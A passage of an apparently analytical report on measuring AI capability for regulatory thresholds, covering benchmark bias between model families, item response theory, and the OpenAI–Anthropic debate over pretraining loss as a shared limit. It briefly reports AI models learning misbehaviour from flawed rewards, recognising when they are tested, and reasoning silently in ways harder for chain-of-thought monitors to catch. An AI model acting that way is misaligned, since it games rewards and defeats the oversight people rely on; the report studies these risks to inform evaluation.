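However, these figures provide little evidence about truly different designs. Kearns, who used the same leaderboard, notes that practically all language models are transformers, so the architecture labels mostly separate one kind of transformer from another. The other studies have the same gap. In Maimon and colleagues' table, 53 of the 60 models use the standard left-to-right design, and the other seven are encoder-decoders, an older design in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the output. The 55 models in *CogArena* include two mixture-of-experts models, both from the Mixtral series, and no state-space or diffusion models.

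Maimon and colleagues found that Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, was strong on everyday language comprehension but weak on specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They attribute this to its training data. A table of scores can't show whether they are right, because each family has its own training data, so the effects of data and architecture can't be separated. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limit. It adjusts the relationship between a model's observable features, such as size, and its abilities separately for each family. This should improve predictions, but the adjustment combines the effects of architecture and training.

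Component and factor analysis can only find dimensions on which the models in a table differ, and transformers with similar training may all be good at something that another design does badly. For example, Allen-Zhu's recurrent models were far worse at recalling a detail from a long text than transformers with similar benchmark averages. Adding a few unusual models to these tables might not help much. If one benchmark out of 40 measured this kind of recall and its scores were unrelated to the rest, it would account for 2.5% of the total variance. An analyst using component analysis would probably attribute that to chance, and in factor analysis it would count as variance specific to one benchmark.

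### Using a general score without trusting it too far

A general factor justifies a rough ranking. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking with one based on their estimate of the general factor, after correcting for contributors and later training. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A regulator could reasonably use a general score to decide which models need closer testing, with a threshold low enough to include many that turn out to be safe. Halting one model and releasing another because of a small difference in scores near the top would be a mistake.

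Equal scores also don't mean equal risk. None of these studies estimates how closely the general factor correlates with the ability to help with a weapon. If the correlation were 0.7, about the same as between benchmarks in different categories, two models with identical general scores would typically differ in that ability by about 70% as much as two models picked at random, and only a direct test of the ability could reveal the difference.

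Maimon and colleagues offer a way to check whether a general score, or a short profile, applies to a new model. They ran a model on 12 tasks, estimated its eight abilities from the results, and used these to predict its scores on the other tasks. For one of the 20 models they tested, the scores differed from the predictions by more than the limit the researchers set. Evaluators could do the same for the first large model of a new architecture, and include tasks aimed at weaknesses found in small controlled experiments, such as exact recall. If the predictions failed, evaluators would know not to rely on the model's general score. Accurate predictions would make the score more credible for the kinds of task they had checked.

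## Whether single questions favour one family over another

Two models can have the same total score even though one got much of its score from questions that suit its family. Answers to individual questions can reveal this. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, the study of 1,000 open models mentioned earlier, reports as a side result that some MMLU questions show DIF between families. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines whether the affected questions decide which of two models scores higher.

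### How to find a family effect

The data are published answers from thousands of open-weight models in five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi. The models took five benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. For each benchmark, Zheng and Yang did the following:

1. They divided the models into two halves by uploader, so that nobody's models appeared in both.
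2. In one half, they estimated each model's abilities from its pattern of answers, without using family labels. They allowed for between 8 and 128 separate dimensions of ability, depending on what best predicted answers they had held back.
3. They estimated how much a model's family still mattered for each question after this adjustment.
4. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest family effects. They chose these within each subject and level of difficulty and weighted them so that the shorter test had the same mix as the full one.
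5. They scored the models in the other half on the shorter test, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.
6. They compared the results with 1,000 random subsets of the same length and mix, because halving a test changes some close results whichever questions go.

Step 3 uses the item response model with a family term, as before, but allows for several abilities:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η + c + δ)))

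Here η (eta) is what the model's abilities contribute on this question, c is how easy the question is, and δ (delta) is the family's remaining advantage. A question's family effect is the gap between the highest and lowest δ among the five families.

This method can find only uneven advantages, since answers alone can't distinguish a uniform one from greater ability.

### Close pairs swap places

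The overall rankings barely changed. Rank correlations between the full and shorter tests ranged from 0.900 to 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped order. Pairs with similar scores were much less stable. The table gives the share of cross-family pairs that swapped:

| Benchmark | Within 1 point: least family effect | Within 1 point: random subset | Within 5 points: least family effect | Within 5 points: random subset |
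|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 23.6% | 4.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 18.0% | 5.9% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

On the first four benchmarks, pairs of models within a point of each other swapped order 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more often than they did on random subsets. The swap rate for MMLU-Pro is close to 50%, and at 50% the order on the full test would not help predict the order on the shorter one. Swaps on these four benchmarks were still more frequent than on random subsets when Zheng and Yang left out any one model family, and when they matched the random subsets to the shorter tests on how well the questions separate strong models from weak ones.

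WinoGrande showed no excess. It has only 1,267 questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Random error alone can reverse a one-point gap between two models, and it may hide any family effect.

No family gained on every benchmark. The same Gemma models gained 2.0 points on average on the shorter version of MMLU and lost 0.5 on the shorter version of HellaSwag. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for family by adjusting each family's scores by a fixed number of points.

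The scoring formula can also change how families compare. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, plotted estimated ability against the average probability that models gave to the right answer on MMLU's questions about government and politics. The points formed separate curves, one consisting mostly of models derived from Mistral. Two models with the same average probability could have different estimated abilities because the item response model gives more weight to questions that distinguish more sharply between stronger and weaker models.

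### How much of the effect comes from family

Zheng and Yang repeated the comparison for close pairs within the same family. On the four benchmarks with an excess, these pairs also swapped about 10 percentage points more often on questions selected for small family effects than on random subsets. Differences between families can't explain those swaps. Such questions probably differ from the rest in other ways, so selecting them changes what the test measures.

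Cross-family pairs had a further excess of 6.7 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 9.3 on HellaSwag, 13.9 on MMLU and 18.0 on MMLU-Pro. Roughly 40% to 60% of the total excess is therefore specific to comparisons between families.

Even that part may reflect real differences in ability. If one family is better at mathematics than its general score would suggest, and an analyst adjusts only for general ability, the mathematics questions will seem to favour that family even though nothing is wrong with them. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* reports such a profile for Qwen2-72B, whose ability in science and mathematics was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its ability in other subjects. For most models, the two were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other.

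Allowing for many dimensions of ability should remove most such differences, but the amount removed depends on how ability is estimated. With a second estimation method, the total excess fell from 24.4 points to 9.2 on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, but only from 28.6 to 23.1 on MMLU-Pro. Some of the original excess may have been ability that the first method did not measure.

Zheng and Yang also tried replacing the selected questions with others that needed the same mix of abilities. Under a strict definition of "the same", they found 28 suitable pairs of questions in MMLU-Pro and one in MMLU, far too few to draw a conclusion. They also tested whether the content of the questions explained the effect. Two language models labelled 250 questions with large family effects and 250 similar questions without them for ten features, such as symbolic reasoning or negation, but none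 of the features reliably distinguished the two groups.

A regulator shouldn't just delete the questions that favour one family. If a threshold concerns virology and one family really is better at virology, deleting the questions that show it would hide the danger. Zheng and Yang don't claim that the shorter test is a better measure. The difference between scores on the two tests is more useful for showing how much a result depends on the choice of questions.

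These findings compare model families and provide almost no evidence about architecture. Nearly all the models are transformers, and the Mistral/Mixtral group combines dense and mixture-of-experts models, which hides one of the few design differences in the data. The benchmarks are also fairly old and don't test dangerous abilities. Still, the results show that families can differ on individual questions even when they share an architecture, a problem that separate thresholds for each architecture wouldn't remove.

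### The same test in several languages

Translated tests are a useful comparison because the same models can be given every version. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven. To separate a language's difficulty from a question's, they took the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages and assumed these were equally hard in every language.

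Relative to English, 48.3% of the other mathematics questions and 31.8% of the other MMLU questions showed DIF. For a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty, translating one of these questions typically changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. As with model families, the overall ranking of models mostly held even though many questions shifted. When Dhar and colleagues chose half the questions using results in one language and ranked new models on them in another, the typical correlation with the full ranking in the second language was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU.

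The questions' ranking by difficulty stayed fairly similar across languages, but their ranking by discrimination, or how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, did not. If discrimination also varied between architectures, a correction based on today's models might fail for stronger ones.

### A band around the cut-off

Zheng and Yang compared pairs of models and did not test a threshold, but their results apply directly if a regulator sets the threshold at a reference model's score. On four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs within a point of each other swapped order, so a model that close to a reference model from another family could easily end up on the other side of the threshold. A model far from the threshold would almost always stay on the same side.

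One remedy is to put a band around the cut-off and require more evidence about any model whose score falls inside it. The band should allow for random error, and for the possibility that the questions favour or penalise a family. Suppose the cut-off is 70% on a test of 10,000 questions. The standard error of a score near 70% is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.46 percentage points

Two standard errors are about 0.9 points. Adding 2 points for a family effect, the size of Gemma's average gain on MMLU, gives a band of about 3 points on either side. Here is how it would apply to four invented models:

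| | Full test | Questions with least family effect | Verdict with one line at 70% | Verdict with a band from 67% to 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64.0% | 65.5% | Below on both | Below |
| Model B | 69.6% | 71.1% | Depends on the questions | More testing |
| Model C | 70.3% | 69.2% | Depends on the questions | More testing |
| Model D | 78.0% | 76.8% | Above on both | Above |

With a single line, the full test would restrict C but not B, and the shorter test would do the opposite. With the band, B and C both get more testing, and the verdicts on A and D don't change.

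A longer test shrinks only the part of the band that allows for random error. With 100 questions, the band would have to extend about 11 points on either side, 9 of them for random error. With 1,000 questions, it would have to extend about 5 points, and adding more questions could never bring that below 2. Adding questions therefore matters more than studying family effects when the test is short, and less when it is long.

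The 2-point allowance is only an illustration. Gemma's gain is an average, so some individual models will have moved further, and Zheng and Yang give it as an example, not as the largest shift they found. Their MMLU-Pro results suggest the allowance should be larger for some tests, since pairs up to five points apart still swapped five times as often as on random subsets. Evaluators should estimate the allowance separately for each test.

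The regulator also has to decide in advance what happens to a model inside the band. Further testing should use new questions, or preferably the dangerous task itself, because repeating the same questions would repeat any family advantage. If the result is still unclear, the cautious choice is to treat the model as having crossed the line, although this will cause some false alarms. The lower edge of the band is also a cut-off, so models at 66.9% and 67.1% would still be treated differently, but the only immediate difference is that the second model would be tested again.

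A threshold based on rank, such as one that places extra duties on the ten highest-scoring models, would be more fragile. Federiakin found that many models on a public leaderboard did not differ by more than their margins of error. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* examined seven pairs of duplicate models whose MMLU scores agreed to within 0.1%, yet one pair ranked 11 places apart.

### Too few models to check a new design

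Zheng and Yang had answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each benchmark, but a new architecture may have only two or three models. For a question that a family gets right about half the time, the standard error of δ is roughly 2/√N, where N is the number of independent models in the family. Distinguishing a δ of 0.5 from zero on one question would therefore take about 64 models. With four models, the margin of error would be ±2, which corresponds to a range from a 12% to an 88% chance of a correct answer.

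Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same model again reduces noise in its answers but doesn't add another test-taker. In their simulations, halving the error in a question's estimated difficulty took about four times as many models. Near-copies also add little, and the 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* came from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

Researchers sometimes fit these formulas to very few models anyway. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues) used 12 language models to estimate the properties of 41,871 questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four common estimation tools in 18,000 simulated conditions. The tools fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable results for individual questions and for rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't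 follow a bell curve. Slower, traditional methods could become impractical at that size.

Evaluators can get more information from each model by recording the probability it gives to the right answer, as well as whether its chosen answer is right. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities to an existing 100 improved the estimates slightly more than adding 100 models with only right or wrong answers. But some developers don't release these probabilities, and they are not directly available for models that reason before answering. Estimates based on right and wrong answers also tended to be higher than those based on probabilities for 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards. If evaluators used one kind of record for transformers and the other for a new design, they could mistake this difference for an effect of architecture.

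Testing groups of questions is more practical than testing each question separately. If four models of a new design answer 100 questions that all require exact recall from a long text, the standard error of their average δ falls to about 0.1, provided the errors are independent. That is precise enough to reveal a weakness in those four models, but not to prove that every model of that design has it.

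Family effects also seem more stable for whole subjects or tasks than for single questions. Zheng and Yang identified the subjects or tasks that most favoured or penalised each family in one half of their data, and in 58 of 60 checks the effect had the same direction in the other half. Of the single questions with the largest family effects in one half, only 32% to 39% were also among those with the largest effects in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

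Any such check requires each model's answer to every question, but developers of closed models usually publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing these answers as a standard part of AI evaluation. For tests of dangerous abilities, developers could share the answers privately with the evaluator, since publishing the questions would help attackers and let other developers train on them.

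## Pretraining loss as a shared limit, from the developers' own records

A regulator could avoid many of the arguments about test questions by measuring how well a model predicts text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a measure for the whole industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both published their companies' figures, which AI companies rarely share.

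### What loss and perplexity measure

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss is its average error at this task:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all T tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives every correct token 90% has a loss of 0.11. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

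Pachocki bases his case for pretraining loss on compression. A good predictor can store a text in less space because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. He thinks modern AI's intelligence comes from training such a compressor on a huge amount of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. If he is right, a falling loss is a sign that a model's abilities are growing in general, including those nobody has thought to test.

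### OpenAI's record and the proposed limits

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on one fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. OpenAI keeps this code out of its training data. Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine learning, explains that models trained on the internet have often seen public tests or close variants of them, so a good score can come from memorization.

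Pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. As it fell, the models first became capable of fluent conversation, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and most recently produced results on open mathematical problems. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released as of November. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and Astra gives it 47%.

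Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened in a few months. Cotra and colleagues estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 rate, a model's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well by then, and models to detect more often that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them.

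His second request is for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. David Manheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*.

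Pachocki gives several reasons for choosing loss, as 机器之心 summarises them:

- One number reflects a wide range of abilities.
- The measure doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do.
- It can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet.
- Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own.

OpenAI's chief scientist told MIT Technology Review that benchmarks are open to interpretation and that developers can game them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026).

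Pachocki does not present the measure as complete. The phrase "and other measurements" could cover tests of the finished model, and OpenAI admits that its held-out text set is small. Pachocki also acknowledges that the figures help competitors judge OpenAI's progress.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a wider proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer has to show it has enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and would tie the first limit to whether people can still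 monitor what models do. They don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which can greatly increase a model's ability without changing its pretraining loss. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

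| Model | OpenAI's loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, 0.279 on Anthropic's code, but their index scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

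These comparisons are within model families. The differences most likely come from training after pretraining, since o1 and o3 are reasoning models and GPT-4o is not. The figures are therefore not evidence about architecture, but the same problem can arise with any architecture.

Loss looks better in Anthropic's figures for 2026. They cover four released models and three internal ones:

| Claude model | Anthropic's loss | Anthropic's index |
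|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and the index rank 20 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order. In the remaining pair, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower index score. Loss can therefore rank models well when one company improves pretraining and later training together. Under a limit on loss, the two would no longer improve together, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put their effort into later training.

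Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much capability would continue to grow under such a limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured their base models' losses on the same texts, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula of this kind:

index = constant − b × loss + c × release date

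Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variance in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their progress would have happened even if loss had not improved.

On those figures, a model that just met a fixed limit in 2028 would score about 14 points higher than one that just met it in 2026. A regulator would have to tighten the limit every year to hold it at the same capability level. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models, especially if a limit made later training the only way to improve. His formula also has no term for architecture. Adding one would test whether models of different designs have the same index score at the same loss and date, though 19 models may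 be too few to tell.

### How a developer could raise its loss

Developers usually want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to want a high one. Kaplan argues that they could get it at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for pretraining loss. To get a low score on a capabilities index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors could catch the lie more easily.

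He lists several ways to raise the loss with little effect on the model's performance after reinforcement learning. Developers normally lower the loss towards the end of pretraining by shrinking each training update, and they could change how they do this. They could also add other training goals, use an objective such as text diffusion, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. A company could make any of these choices without deliberately cheating, because it might have other reasons for them and no incentive to avoid them. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that regulatory scrutiny might deter such gaming.

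Pretraining loss is sensitive to small changes in a model's output probabilities. Suppose a developer cuts every probability by 5% and spreads the removed probability evenly over all possible tokens. The loss rises by about 0.05, which is more than OpenAI's loss fell in two years at the earlier rate, or about what it fell in four months of 2026. The most likely token stays the same, so the model can still write the same text. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z.

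An evaluator could reverse a crude trick like the 5% one by adjusting the probabilities before scoring, but choices made during training are harder to undo. To reduce their effect, the evaluator could give every model the same short period of extra training on similar text before measuring its loss, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for benchmarks. This should remove most of the effect of an unfamiliar format and perhaps some of the effect of an unusual end to pretraining.

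Manheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, although he accepts that a developer could deliberately worsen it on a particular set of text. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. He also objects that a limit on models doesn't stop companies from discovering better training methods, which they could use all at once when the limit ended. He would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models.

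### What a limit on pretraining might encourage

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI more dangerous. Developers would probably apply very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models, or move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic rewards. A mistake in even one reward can teach a model to behave badly to get high scores, and heavier reinforcement learning strengthens the effect.

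His evidence comes from automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same round of later training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising when it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour. All four models came from one company, so they can't show whether the same would happen elsewhere. The table also doesn't compare a small base model given heavy reinforcement learning with a large one given little, which is the choice developers would face under a limit.

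OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts much of the evidence for this. OpenAI found that models can do a wider range of tasks without written reasoning as loss falls, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors would improve as well. He and OpenAI disagree about which danger grows faster, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an experiment that settles it.

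Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of measurement: general capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much people still take part. Outside evaluators would work within each company and test its internal models. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days for evaluators to test a newly trained model before the company uses it for AI research.

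Adding a general index would correct the mistake in OpenAI's record. If a model crossed the threshold with either a loss below 0.88 or an index score above 140, GPT-4.5 would cross on loss, o1 and o3 on the index, and GPT-4o on neither. However, evaluators would have to test models again during later training, so developers would lose some of the simplicity that attracted Pachocki to loss.

### Two records on two scales

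Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. The gap exists because each company measures loss on its own code with its own software, so it doesn't show that Claude 1 was far better at predicting text than Astra is. A common limit of 0.70 would still have caught every Claude model since the first and none of OpenAI's. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan says that people can compare only the slopes of the two curves.

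The slopes of the loss curves can show when a company speeds up, as OpenAI did in 2026, but not which company is improving faster. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's fell by 0.042 over almost the same period, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's fall was more than three times as large, but as a share of the starting value the two falls were nearly the same, 16% and 15%. Neither comparison is clearly right, because some of any text is impossible to predict and that part differs between the two companies' code.

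### How tokens distort loss, and the correction

Part of the gap comes from how each company's models split text into tokens. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. With a larger vocabulary, more long words have their own token, so a text contains fewer tokens and each one is harder to predict.

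Suppose two models both give a word a 1 in 8 chance of coming next. The first model treats the word as a single token, so its loss on that token is ln 8, or 2.08. The second model splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its total loss is also 2.08, but its average loss per token is 0.69. The second model looks better when loss is averaged per token, even though both models predict the word equally well.

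The correction is to add up the loss over the whole text and divide by the text's length in bytes, the units in which computers store text. Loss calculated with natural logarithms is in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats, so

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Here are two invented models on one text of 4,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 1,000 | 1,200 |
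| Loss per token | 0.90 nats | 0.80 nats |
| Total loss | 900 nats | 960 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.32 | 0.35 |

B has the lower loss per token, but A predicts the text better. A could compress the text to about 162 bytes and B to about 173, not counting the size of the models. A limit of 0.85 nats per token would restrict B but not A, the stronger predictor.

This matters for the two companies because, as Manheim notes, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Claude models look closer to the limit than they are. Three OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. The adjustment is easy, but the difference in tokens probably explains less than half of the gap between the published figures. Astra's loss is 3.2 times Fable 5.2's, so Anthropic would have to split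 text into more than three times as many tokens as OpenAI does to explain the whole gap. The rest presumably comes from differences between the two codebases and in how the companies measure loss.

OpenAI's curve may have the same problem. The company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens for the same text, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.859 on the old scale. That difference equals two years of progress at the earlier rate, so an uncorrected change could have hidden a real improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, partly because newer models train on more code. Mowshowitz doubts this, and Ivanov found that his results barely changed whether he measured loss on code, web pages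 or a mixture of other texts.

### Diffusion models and the missing exact figure

Measuring loss per byte puts all models that write from left to right on one scale, including transformers, recurrent models and hybrids. Each of them assigns an exact probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion language model usually doesn't, because it can fill in the same text in many different orders (3.6 million for ten tokens). Its developers normally average over a sample of these orders, which gives an upper bound on the loss.

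A case with only two orders shows why the reported loss is an upper bound. Suppose the model picks one of the orders at random and would produce a certain short text with probability 50% in the first and 10% in the second. Its overall probability of producing the text is 30%, which is a loss of 1.20. The reported figure is instead the average of the losses for the two orders, 0.69 and 2.30. That average is 1.50, which is about 0.3 too high. In a real model, nobody knows the size of this error.

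The error makes a diffusion model look less capable than it is, so a model could cross a safety limit undetected. A model with a reported bound of 0.74 might have a true loss of 0.73 or 0.69, and only a loss of 0.69 would cross a limit of 0.70. The error is smaller for models that work in short blocks. A block of four tokens has 24 possible orders, so evaluators could in principle calculate the exact loss. A regulator would need either a stricter limit or a direct test of abilities for models that work on the whole text at once.

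Kaplan also lists text diffusion among the training choices that raise the measured loss. A developer could therefore escape a loss limit by changing architecture for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Confident mistakes and hidden weaknesses

Even when loss is measured exactly on a common text, it can be low while the model's answers are wrong, as Veličković and colleagues showed for perplexity in January 2026. For example, suppose a correct solution has 1,000 tokens, and a model gives 999 of them a probability of 99.9% each but the decisive digit only 1%. Its average loss is about 0.006, close to perfect, yet it would almost certainly get the answer wrong. A model that gave every token 99% would have a higher loss, 0.010, but would get the decisive digit right 99% of the time.

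Architecture can determine which rare tokens a model gets wrong. Mamba's failures in Jelassi and colleagues' phone-book test barely affect its average loss, because long random strings are rare in ordinary text. Nakamura and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts models that differed in reasoning at equal training loss. These cases bear more directly on architecture than Kaplan's pairs do, and they show that models with the same loss can have different abilities even without any later training.

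The type of text could also favour some designs over others. Closing brackets, the transformer's strong point in Li and Merrill's comparison, are common in code, so a test made of code might rank a transformer and a hybrid differently from a test made of essays. Ivanov's results partly ease this concern, because losses on his three mixtures of text were strongly correlated, although losses on individual datasets were not always as closely correlated.

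### A private text held by an outside body

An independent body could collect a private set of texts, run every developer's base model on it and report bits per byte. That would put the left-to-right models of all companies on the same scale, which isn't possible with the published records. Ivanov has done a version of this for open-weight models, using nine datasets written after every model's training cutoff. For closed models, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could run the test inside the company, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over its model.

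The set would need to be large. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats and the tokens are independent, 10,000 tokens give a standard error of 0.02, about as much as OpenAI's loss used to fall in a year. A million tokens reduce it to 0.002. Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the body would need more tokens to reach the same precision, though comparing models on the same text removes some of the error.

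The test text would be kept secret to stop developers from making their models predict it badly, for example by leaving similar material out of the training data. Training on the text would not help a developer stay under the limit, because it would lower the model's loss and bring it closer to the limit. The body should therefore use several kinds of text and keep their proportions secret until after the test. It should also check whether a model's loss on one kind is suspiciously high for its ability.

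The body would have to replace the texts as newer models trained on more recent data. New texts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the body could run a few reference models on both sets and adjust the limit by the difference. This assumes that the change of texts affects every architecture equally. If all the reference models were transformers, a new set with more long repeated passages could look easier even though it was just as hard for a recurrent model. The reference models should therefore include at least one of each important design.

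Measuring loss on a common text would make it usable for comparing pretrained models, but it still would not be a safe limit on capability. The equal losses of o1 and GPT-4o suggest that they have the same base model, and if they do, their losses would be about the same on any shared text. Loss is better suited to triggering early tests. When a base model's loss fell below an agreed number of bits per byte, its developer would notify the evaluators, who would test its dangerous abilities before and during reinforcement learning. A model above that number would still get the same tests once its general capability passed a separate threshold, and a diffusion model without an exact loss would go straight to testing.

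## Scales built to put all models on one axis

Most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years, and many pairs of models have no benchmark results in common. A lasting threshold on test scores therefore needs a scale that still works after individual tests fall out of use. Researchers have built such scales by using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks, by rating what each question demands, and by timing how long people take to complete a task.

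### Linking benchmarks through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

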